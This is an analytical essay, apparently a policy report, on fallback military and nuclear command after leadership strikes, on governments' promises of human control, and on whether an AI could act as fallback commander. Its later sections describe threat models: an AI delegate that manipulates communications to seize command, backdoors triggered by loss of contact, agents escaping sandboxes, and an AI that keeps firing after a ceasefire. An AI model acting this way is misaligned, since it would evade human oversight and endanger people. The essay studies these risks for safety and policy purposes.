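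Kim gives up little by publishing the clause. He keeps full control while he is alive and in contact, but an enemy has to consider that killing him might not stop a launch. President Johnson got the opposite result in 1964 by denying a real delegation. 38 North reads the clause partly as a message to foreign and domestic audiences that a strike on the leadership would bring nuclear retaliation. The message may be effective even if the arrangements behind it are poor, and those arrangements would be hard to test without attacking.

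### Fear of decapitation and the place of AI

Iran and North Korea both responded to the danger of leadership strikes by delegating authority in advance. Both governments are highly centralised and suspicious of their own officials, so this is some evidence that fear of decapitation can overcome a ruler's reluctance to share power. Iran went further in practice, but with weapons that would do much less harm if misused. North Korea's delegation goes further in its published form, though its leader can grant or withhold it.

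The only AI in either case helped the attacker. If such systems make leaders easier to find, more governments will have reason to worry about who gives orders after a strike, and some are already studying Iran's example. *Mosaic Defence* (Mohan, 2026), for instance, considers what the doctrine means for India. But attackers can also use these systems to search for the people who hold delegated authority. Thirty-one provincial commanders with three or four successors each total 124 to 155 people, fewer than the number of senior officials Israel says it killed in a month. Scattered provincial officers are harder to trace than ministers in the capital, and the Iranian commands kept working. A state that expected to lose these officers too might look for a fallback that nobody could assassinate, but neither case shows whether it would choose a machine.

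Iran responded to the killing of its commanders in two wars by reorganising its high command. On 10 August 2026, with war against the United States under way again, Mojtaba Khamenei ordered the armed forces to finish merging the general staff with the headquarters that runs joint operations. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the aim was to speed up decisions and improve coordination between the Guards and the regular army. Iran was trying to strengthen its central command, even though its doctrine of mosaic defence had prepared provincial units to operate without one.

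## 2022 to 2026: government promises of human control, and whether they cover fallback command

Iran and North Korea prepared for leadership strikes by giving authority to people. Since 2022, most nuclear states have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, however much AI they use. These promises are fairly clear while the leaders are alive, but much less clear once they are dead.

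In January 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". That wording would not have excluded a dead hand, because a human leader would authorize the weapons' use by switching it on. Some later promises are stricter.

### The promises and their legal force

The strictest promise is in a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in August 2022 to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the text. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The promise therefore covers the handling of warning data before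 a decision and the launch after it. It is a political statement and is not legally binding.

Two months earlier, Britain had promised in its defence AI strategy, also only as policy, that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times".

The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration repeated the promise in slightly different words in May 2026, but a later president could drop it.

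Congress put a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions, though it does not prohibit anything. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred the government from spending money on using an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon, but it did not become law.

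On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their published summaries of the meeting, but they signed no agreement. A Chinese policy paper a year later said that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and keep the relevant weapons under control.

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considered human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. But it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not define them. In its 2026 report to the treaty conference, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the top military and political leaders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers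 of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the same report as calling this approach "an immutable constant".

General Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, was less categorical in December 2024. He said that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025). He explained that his forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine operations, an objection that better technology could remove.

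India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over such decisions and has urged all nuclear states to endorse it. The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. A promise would be awkward for Israel because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

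Some states without nuclear weapons have been wary of the principle too. The first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included the human-control promise, but the final version left it out. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states feared that the promise would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. A document from a 2024 summit in South Korea, endorsed by the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, did include the promise.

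### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

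The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations names the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond command systems and to recognise that states manage those systems differently.

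The governments that raised these objections were willing to promise human control in their own words, but would not accept an outside demand for it, even one that was not legally binding. Their objections do not amount to a defence of automatic launch. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a much broader agreement, asking nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The proposal creates no obligation. If "always" applies to nuclear command, it should also apply after a government has been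 destroyed, but the proposal does not settle what control would mean then.

### Three cases

The entries below apply each government's promise to three situations. In the first, the leaders are alive and ask an AI for advice. In the second, they are dead, and an officer uses an AI's assessment to decide whether to fire. In the third, they are dead, and a system fires by itself on authority they gave it earlier. The entries are interpretations, because no government has explained how its promise would apply in these situations.

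| Promise | Living leader consults an AI | Officer relies on an AI's assessment | System fires on earlier authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Allowed, if people help prepare the advice | Allowed, if people help make the assessment | Apparently excluded |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Allowed | Unclear; an officer is not a political leader | Unclear |
| American posture, 2022 and 2026 | Allowed, if people help prepare the advice | Unclear if the officer, not a president, decides | Apparently excluded |
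| American law, fiscal year 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Contrary to stated policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| India, 2026, and Pakistan | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Allowed, with oversight | Allowed, with oversight | Apparently excluded |

None of the promises stops a living leader from consulting an AI. Under the Biden and Xi wording, a president could accept a machine's recommendation within seconds and the decision would still be formally human. The joint promise of 2022 is stricter because it also requires people to take part in "informing" the decision.

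The word "informing" matters even more if the leaders are dead, because an officer in a bunker might depend entirely on the AI's report. He would satisfy most of the promises by turning the key himself. Only a promise that covers "informing" would require people to help establish the facts.

Another difficulty is that the American promises refer to decisions by the president. They cover a legal successor, who becomes president or acts as one. They cover a general with delegated authority only if he is carrying out a decision the president made in advance, not if he is making his own.

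The American texts are clearer about a system that fires by itself. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A president who programmed responses in advance would have chosen targets, but "operator" most naturally means someone working the system when it fires. The law's phrase "positive human actions in execution" also suggests that a person must act at that point.

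A promise limited to AI may also not cover simpler machines. RSIS uses "AI" in nuclear command to mean systems trained on large amounts of data, not systems that follow pre-programmed rules. The automatic trigger that Soviet engineers designed needed only sensors and fixed conditions. Under the RSIS definition, it would fall outside the UN resolution's clause on systems that "autonomously initiate decisions", but the resolution's general demand for human control would still apply. The joint promise of 2022 does not have this gap because it does not depend on the technology used.

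### Whether switching the system on counts as control

A government with an automatic system could argue that its leader exercised control by choosing the targets, setting the conditions and switching the system on. Russia could say that these decisions were the "decisive" human role it has promised, so its promise does not clearly exclude the automatic mode that General Khalin described.

Britain's letters of last resort give this argument some support. Britain promises political control "at all times", but if the prime minister and every deputy were dead, the only political control left would be an instruction in a letter. If that counts as political control, a program containing the same instruction might seem to count too, except that the letter relies on a submarine captain, who has to establish that the government is gone and could refuse to fire.

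States have set out more exact criteria for human control in debates about conventional autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report on what states think such control requires. People need enough information about the weapon and the circumstances, and must be able to exercise judgement. They must also be able to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the weapon.

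A leader can set some of these limits in advance, for example by making the authority expire after 24 hours. But a dead leader cannot learn what has happened, change the mission or stop it. By this test, the leader may be responsible for the launch but does not control it. Nuclear states have not agreed to apply the test to their nuclear weapons, and Russia rejects even discussion of "forms and degrees" of human involvement.

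The case for treating the earlier decision as control is strongest when the leader switches the system on during a warning and can still switch it off. While alive, the leader is "on the loop", meaning able to stop the machine, which can act without permission. This supervision ends when the leader dies, which is the situation the system exists for. An officer with the power to cancel could continue the supervision, but the system would then no longer be fully automatic.

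A state that has promised human control over "the decision" could therefore argue that a dead hand is consistent with its promise. This would be much harder to argue if the state had promised human involvement in "executing" the decision.

### What is being added to nuclear command

Su and colleagues group current and possible uses of AI in nuclear command into three areas: strategic warning (detecting and tracking a possible attack), decision support (including collecting and analysing data and presenting it to leaders), and adaptive targeting (working out new targets or responses as a war develops).

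Much of this extends existing automation. Agahi notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also sees benefits in operational planning and in predictive maintenance, which estimates when equipment will fail. A mistaken maintenance forecast could ground a bomber but could not make a harmless event look like an attack.

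In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped analyse and interpret vast amounts of data. His predecessor had said in 2024 that AI gave the United States a "decision advantage" and could help combine conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. Neither remark shows that AI has any part in authorising a launch.

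In 2025, Air Force and Space Force officers ruled out a launch decision by a machine alone. That excludes very little, because AI could still filter the warning data, estimate what the enemy intends and rank the options before the president sees them. Whether that is consistent with the promise about "informing" depends on what the people involved do. Kimball quotes Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, who warned that AI merging many data sources may create "false confidence" in the result.

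Other governments disclose less. The British defence ministry said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive uses. China is building a wider network of warning radars and satellites, but Su and colleagues found no direct link between that work and AI.

Pakistan has a strong reason to want faster analysis. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this short warning time as a significant incentive to add AI. It is at least as strong a reason to protect the command centres and wait, because even a perfect computer could not give leaders time to deliberate in 30 seconds.

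### Why promises are hard to verify

One of Lin's five principles for using AI with nuclear weapons is that international commitments are difficult to verify. Other arms control is easier to verify because the weapons are large. Kimball, for example, proposes freezing the number of strategic launchers and says states could monitor this remotely with their own intelligence. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 of these launchers.

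Satellite photographs of a missile silo do not show whether a person or a program would send the launch order. Both arrangements could use the same computers, cables and rockets and differ only in a software setting. To check that setting, inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and they might learn how to disable them. Even if they found that a person had to send the order, engineers could change the software after they left.

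States also lack an agreed definition of the systems they would be checking. According to Su and colleagues, China's term for nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to software and applications, while the US term includes the infrastructure for warning, planning, making decisions and directing forces. Two governments could therefore make the same promise about their "command systems" and mean different things.

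### What has been proposed instead

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball proposes that states keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, keep AI out of nuclear target selection, and report regularly to a group of international experts on the AI they use and how they limit its risks.

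Physical separation would make an automatic launch much harder, even if the software failed or an enemy hacked it. Other states could not confirm that the separation existed, but the state that built it would be safer from its own mistakes.

The same is true of a fail-safe review, in which a government searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could cause an accidental or unauthorised launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called in September 2026 for every nuclear state to carry out reviews that cover AI. A government can review its systems without trusting its rivals or showing them anything. But the purpose of a review is to prevent launches that nobody intended, so a dead hand that worked exactly as its leaders wished might pass.

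Su and colleagues propose that states work out which features of AI they find destabilising, agree on testing standards and improve their crisis hotlines. They also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, covering any vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms. Such a ban might keep nuclear weapons off robotic submarines, but would not necessarily stop a computer from ordering the launch of an ordinary missile.

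They also suggest regulating behaviour that other states can see. They cite two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities, which set rules for encounters without limiting the number of weapons. In addition, they want states to ensure that drones do not target nuclear infrastructure. AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025.

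A rule against attacking nuclear command would be easier to monitor than a rule about software, because an explosion at a radar site or a command post is hard to hide. It would also reduce the fear that makes a state want fallback command. But states would have to give up early strikes against an enemy's leaders and communications, a tactic the United States has often relied on.

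## Whether AI would replace human officers as the fallback commander

Most official promises of human control concern nuclear weapons, so a government could give an AI fallback command of its conventional forces without breaking those promises. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which picks its own targets, a fallback commander would send orders to whole units once the people entitled to give those orders were dead or out of reach. No state has announced such a system. The closest known example is a "virtual commander" in a Chinese military laboratory. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes it as having supreme authority over Chinese forces in large computer war games. China forbids AI to lead troops outside the simulation.

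### An officer and an AI as delegate

Nobody has published a test of an AI as fallback commander, so any comparison with human officers has to rely on what happened to human delegates and how AI systems behave in other jobs. The points below without a named source are inferences from that record.

An AI would probably survive a first strike better than human officers would. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", and notes that Russia lost general after general there to precision strikes. Software has no phone, bodyguards or relatives for an enemy to track, and a ministry can install copies in dozens of places, though each copy still needs a computer, electricity and a radio, which an enemy can find. But if two surviving copies lose touch with each other, both may take command,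 just as a broken line of succession could produce "multiple presidents". Ranking the copies helps only if the lower-ranked one can tell that the higher-ranked one is gone.

A human officer and an AI would both find it hard to judge whether the leaders are really dead. An AI can test hundreds of communication channels without getting tired, but its data may be wrong. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN story about the war with Iran, in which an analyst using AI wrote an "entirely false" report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship and had planes in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. A person and an AI made this error together, so it does not show which would do worse alone. Presumably somebody had the time and access to check the report, but after a leadership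 strike there might be nobody able to do so.

An officer is a weaker safeguard if he learns about the war from the same software. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who ran the war games on nuclear command, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers, but AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment".

Officers depart from their instructions out of fear, ambition or misunderstanding. An AI would not share these motives unless its training had produced something like them, but it would still have to interpret instructions that never cover every case. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, take over some human authority when they interpret their own rules and choose when to ask for help. In one example, the shade of a tree changes the apparent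 colour of an enemy vehicle, and the agent can either proceed with less confidence or send another sensor. An AI fallback commander could not ask its leaders for help, so it would have to decide every doubtful case itself.

In 2026, AI agents did not reliably keep to their authorised tasks. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) mentions agents that escaped the isolated computer environments meant to contain them, hacked companies and probed government websites. A list of incidents gives no failure rate, because it leaves out the tasks that went as intended. But even a good record on everyday tasks would be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour in a situation it had met only in simulation.

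An AI could stop firing within a second of receiving a valid order, whereas Iranian fire took about two days to die down after the April 2026 truce. But damaged communications probably caused much of that delay, and they would delay an order to an AI too. The AI would also have to reject forged orders, so its designers would probably require a code with each order. If everyone who held the code was dead, a lawful successor could not authenticate an order. An officer can act on weaker evidence, such as a news broadcast or a call from a commander he knows, though an enemy can fake both.

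Officers can also refuse a senseless order. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, notes that soldiers can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". Most Russian missile divisions once ignored a mistaken preliminary command. After a leadership strike, a senseless order is likely to be an old one that made sense when the leader wrote it. Engineers could program an AI to refuse orders on stated grounds, and it might do so more consistently than a frightened officer, but they could include only the grounds they had anticipated.

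### Why a state might choose a machine

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, expects AI to control military operations entirely in wars after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements. He thinks any force that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. His forecast assumes AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person. He cites Maven, an American system that made targeting five times faster, and a further ten times faster after the language model Claude was added. Using Maven, American forces planned and carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

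The military that carried out those strikes had its headquarters intact, so they are little evidence about fallback command. But they do suggest why a state might want AI in that role. A force used to that pace would slow down sharply if it lost its headquarters, and a surviving copy of the software might be the quickest replacement. Schwartz and Horowitz add that faster conventional war could make countries fear a rapid defeat and tempt them to automate nuclear command too.

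A machine might also coordinate units that cannot reach the capital. Under mosaic defence, Iran's scattered units probably struggled to time their launches together. Officers can follow a timetable written before the war, but it goes out of date as launchers are lost. Copies of the same program, given the same reports, could each work out the same new timetable without exchanging messages. If their reports differed, they might produce different timetables, so this advantage would shrink as communications got worse.

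#### Fear of a coup

A ruler who fears his own generals has a further reason to prefer an AI as the fallback commander. Naming an officer to that role gives the officer a motive to remove the ruler, and shows other plotters whose support they need. An AI with no ambitions avoids both problems.

This inference builds on an older argument about loyalty. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) suggested that authoritarian governments might use autonomous weapons to oppress their own people and stay in power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could replace human workers, including soldiers, with systems loyal to a single person. But Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) points out that autocrats who use AI only to watch people still rely on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey.

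China offers the most detailed evidence of such distrust. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, only one remained, and he had never commanded troops in the field. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, attributes both the purges and the army's turn to AI to the same distrust. He cites analysts who studied thousands of procurement requests and concluded that Chinese leaders may want AI to make up for a weak officer corps. This evidence concerns tools to help commanders while Xi is alive, and Lim reports no plan for a machine to take over after Xi's death.

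Official Chinese writing, however, suggests that humans would keep command. Lim searched the military's newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, for articles that explicitly leave the final decision to a human commander. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject. Because the newspaper prints only what the authorities allow, it is good evidence of policy but not of what officers think.

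China is also preparing officers to act on their own. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* finds that the army wants front-line commanders to plan independently how to reach the objectives their superiors set. Singer says that a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI found none about nuclear decisions, and that Beijing wants AI to help it direct operations from the capital.

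A ruler's distrust of officers can also make the AI less reliable. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leader wants to hear, and that these reports become data for the army's AI. Systems that rely on sensors are much less exposed to this, but an AI fallback commander would need to know which units had fuel, ammunition and trained crews, and would get much of that from human reports. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the army's newspaper also warned that AI models themselves alter facts to suit their users.

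#### What the ruler gives up

Singer considers it very unlikely that any leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine in advance, and he thinks authoritarian leaders are the least inclined to give up important decisions. But his main reason, that leaders trust their own judgement, is less convincing for a decision that would be made after the leader's death. Fallback authority does not reduce a ruler's power while he is alive and in contact with his forces, just as a British prime minister loses no power by writing a letter of last resort.

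The arrangement still carries a risk for the ruler, because the forces must be ready to obey the machine before he dies. A plotter who controlled the machine could cut the ruler's communications, let the machine take command and then use it against him. The ruler would therefore have to worry about the engineers who maintained the machine, as well as ambitious generals.

### Reasons to keep people in the job

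Armed forces already have human delegates and a doctrine for using them. Under the US Army's doctrine of mission command, a superior states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* quotes the Army's definition of it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making". At least one service falls short of this in practice. In *Airmen Out Paced*, Lostumbo writes that the Air Force expects airmen to cope when communications and chains of command break, but has not yet reorganised itself to make that work. He recommends defining people's roles more clearly and investing in spare capacity.

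AI could support these delegates without replacing them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the American military to use AI in ways that strengthen mission command. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends smaller staffs assisted by AI agents, partly because Chinese strikes and cyberattacks threaten large headquarters. Under its proposal, officers would be the fallback for the AI, ready to take control if the networks fail.

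Rulers also have reason to distrust a delegate they cannot inspect, especially one that an enemy can attack in advance. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how an enemy could corrupt a model's training data, feed it false sensor readings during a war, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a particular trigger occurs. Loss of contact with the capital would be an effective trigger because the model would seldom encounter it in peacetime. Testers could simulate that loss, but the sabotage might depend on a detail they left out. An enemy can also bribe or blackmail officers, but only one at a time.

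For now, an AI commander would also depend heavily on people to carry out its orders. Steckler, a former company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the internet and the power grid. Crews still have to load larger attack drones onto catapults. He also expects change to be slow, noting that the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command until 2019. Crews can refuse an AI commander's orders, which limits the damage it could do but also makes it less useful to a ruler who distrusts those crews.

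The law is another obstacle. *Meaningful human command* (2023) states that every military unit, human or machine, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. It proposes "advance control directives", instructions that a commander gives an autonomous system in advance so that an identifiable person remains responsible for its actions. A government might cite such a directive as the legal basis for a fallback AI. But a commander killed in the first strike could neither supervise the system nor answer for its conduct, so the government would have to name a living officer to do both.

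### What a misaligned delegate would change

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. People can normally respond to signs of misalignment by shutting the system down, retraining it or narrowing its permissions. An AI fallback commander would take over when the people who could do this were dead or cut off. It would also gain more power than it had ever held in service, so its earlier good behaviour would be weaker evidence than usual that it could be trusted.

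Copies of one model would share its flaws. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call it "algorithmic monoculture" when a military relies on the same models throughout and so loses the variety of thinking that might reveal the models' mistakes.

Suppose a country has 31 regional commands, as Iran does, and each delegate has a 2 percent chance of dangerously misreading its instructions.

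| | 31 officers who err independently | 31 copies with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failed commands | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 47% | 2% |
| Chance that all fail | Almost zero | 2% |

If a country can survive one bad regional command but not 31, the officers are much safer. If a single mistake would be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons, the AI copies look better at the same error rate. In practice, both would fall between the two columns, because officers share training and orders, and copies in different regions receive different information.

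A third danger arises if the AI also reports whether the leaders can be reached. Militaries may want AI to manage damaged networks, and the same system could then influence the condition that gives it command. For example, it could send a minister's call over a failing link or classify a real message as a forgery. A misaligned system might do this because command would help it reach its aims, and a faulty one might do it by accident. The chance of a mistaken attack, *e* in the model given earlier, would then depend partly on what the AI was trying to achieve, so engineers could not estimate it from equipment failures alone. Separate equipment that the AI cannot alter, or a person with a telephone, could check for contact instead.

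These dangers are inferred, and no military is known to have caught an AI falsely claiming that its leaders had been lost. Steckler doubts that AI could seize military power, because it would have to want to, be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and find people careless enough to give it the means. A state that appointed an AI as fallback commander would largely meet the last condition, at least for the forces connected to the AI.

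### Three safeguards when nobody is at the top

In Torges's account, a military turns a general order such as "Take and hold this island" into many narrower ones, and people at each level can refuse to carry them out. A corrupted order therefore does not automatically reach the whole force. Machines that obey perfectly would remove this check. At the extreme, one person would command a fully autonomous force, and a hacker, a plotter or a misaligned system could take all of it by compromising that single point of control. The danger begins before a force is fully autonomous, because it depends on how few points control a decisive share of the force.

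Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, borrowed from nuclear command. He is mainly concerned with an enemy or a plotter taking over the top of the hierarchy, so we can only infer how well the safeguards would work if the top no longer existed.

Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders, which requires codes and well-protected communications. After a leadership strike, a code can still prove that nobody has altered the dead leader's instructions, but not that the conditions for using them have been met. New leaders also need a way to authenticate their own orders. Spare codes stored outside the capital would provide one, but each extra set increases the risk that an enemy or a plotter could steal one.

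Containment limits how much of the force one compromised point can reach and avoids a vulnerability shared by every part. It holds up best when leaders are gone, because a regional system with no link to other regions' weapons stays confined even if the government no longer exists. But containment would remove much of the coordination that made a machine attractive. The regions would also need different models, because 31 copies of one model would all share the same flaw.

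Safeguards for soundness of command check the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. If both parties work in the capital, one strike may kill them both, so the second party has to be somewhere else. It could be an officer in the region who must agree before the AI can attack a new kind of target.

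Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, but often to resist soundness, which limits it. A ruler might resist soundness less in fallback command, because a check that begins after his death does not limit him while he is alive. The ruler may still object that an officer who can refuse to retaliate makes retaliation less certain and so weakens deterrence.

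### From planning aid to regional commander

A hypothetical war illustrates how a government could appoint an AI commander through a series of small decisions. A country is fighting a stronger neighbour that has begun killing its generals, and the country's eastern region already uses an AI planning aid.

| What changes | Who permits it |
|---|---|
| The aid proposes plans, and officers write the orders | The defence minister, who buys it |
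| The headquarters cuts its staff so that it can hide and move, and the aid drafts the orders | The chief of the general staff |
| The aid sends routine orders for supplies and drone patrols without approval | The regional commander |
| The aid joins the line of succession, behind the commander and two deputies, for at most 72 hours and only to defend the region | The president |
| Units receive instructions to obey messages that carry the aid's code | The chief of the general staff |
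| The aid takes command when the three officers are dead or unreachable | A duty officer who confirms the loss of contact, if the president required one; otherwise nobody |
| Batteries fire on the aid's orders | Each battery commander; nobody, in the case of autonomous drones |

The early steps resemble current practice or proposals. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. CSIS has recommended smaller staffs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise, systems that suggest actions but cannot carry them out, and agents with authority to act. The planning aid becomes an agent when the regional commander lets it send routine orders, probably to save his staff time.

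No state is known to have added an AI to its line of succession. Even the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon announced in September 2026 does not do this. In *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, Peniston (2026) describes it as the American military's twelfth combatant command, and Keating says it will oversee the use of drones and AI.

On the twelfth day of the hypothetical war, a missile kills the eastern commander and both deputies. The duty officer tries a separate telephone line, gets no answer and confirms the loss of contact. The AI takes command and holds the front with artillery and drones, as the president instructed.

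Thirty hours later, the surviving ministers agree to a ceasefire and announce it by radio. The codes for the eastern region were in the headquarters that the missile destroyed, so the ministers' order has no valid code. The AI treats the order as an enemy trick and continues to send fire orders. It is following its instructions correctly, and nobody has hacked it. Some battery commanders hear the broadcast and stop, but the drones keep attacking. Unless somebody finds another way to stop them, the attacks can continue for 42 more hours, until the AI's authority expires.

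The president could have prevented this by letting any two surviving officers in the region suspend the AI without a code. But the enemy could then have disabled the region's defences by capturing two officers and forcing them to give the order.
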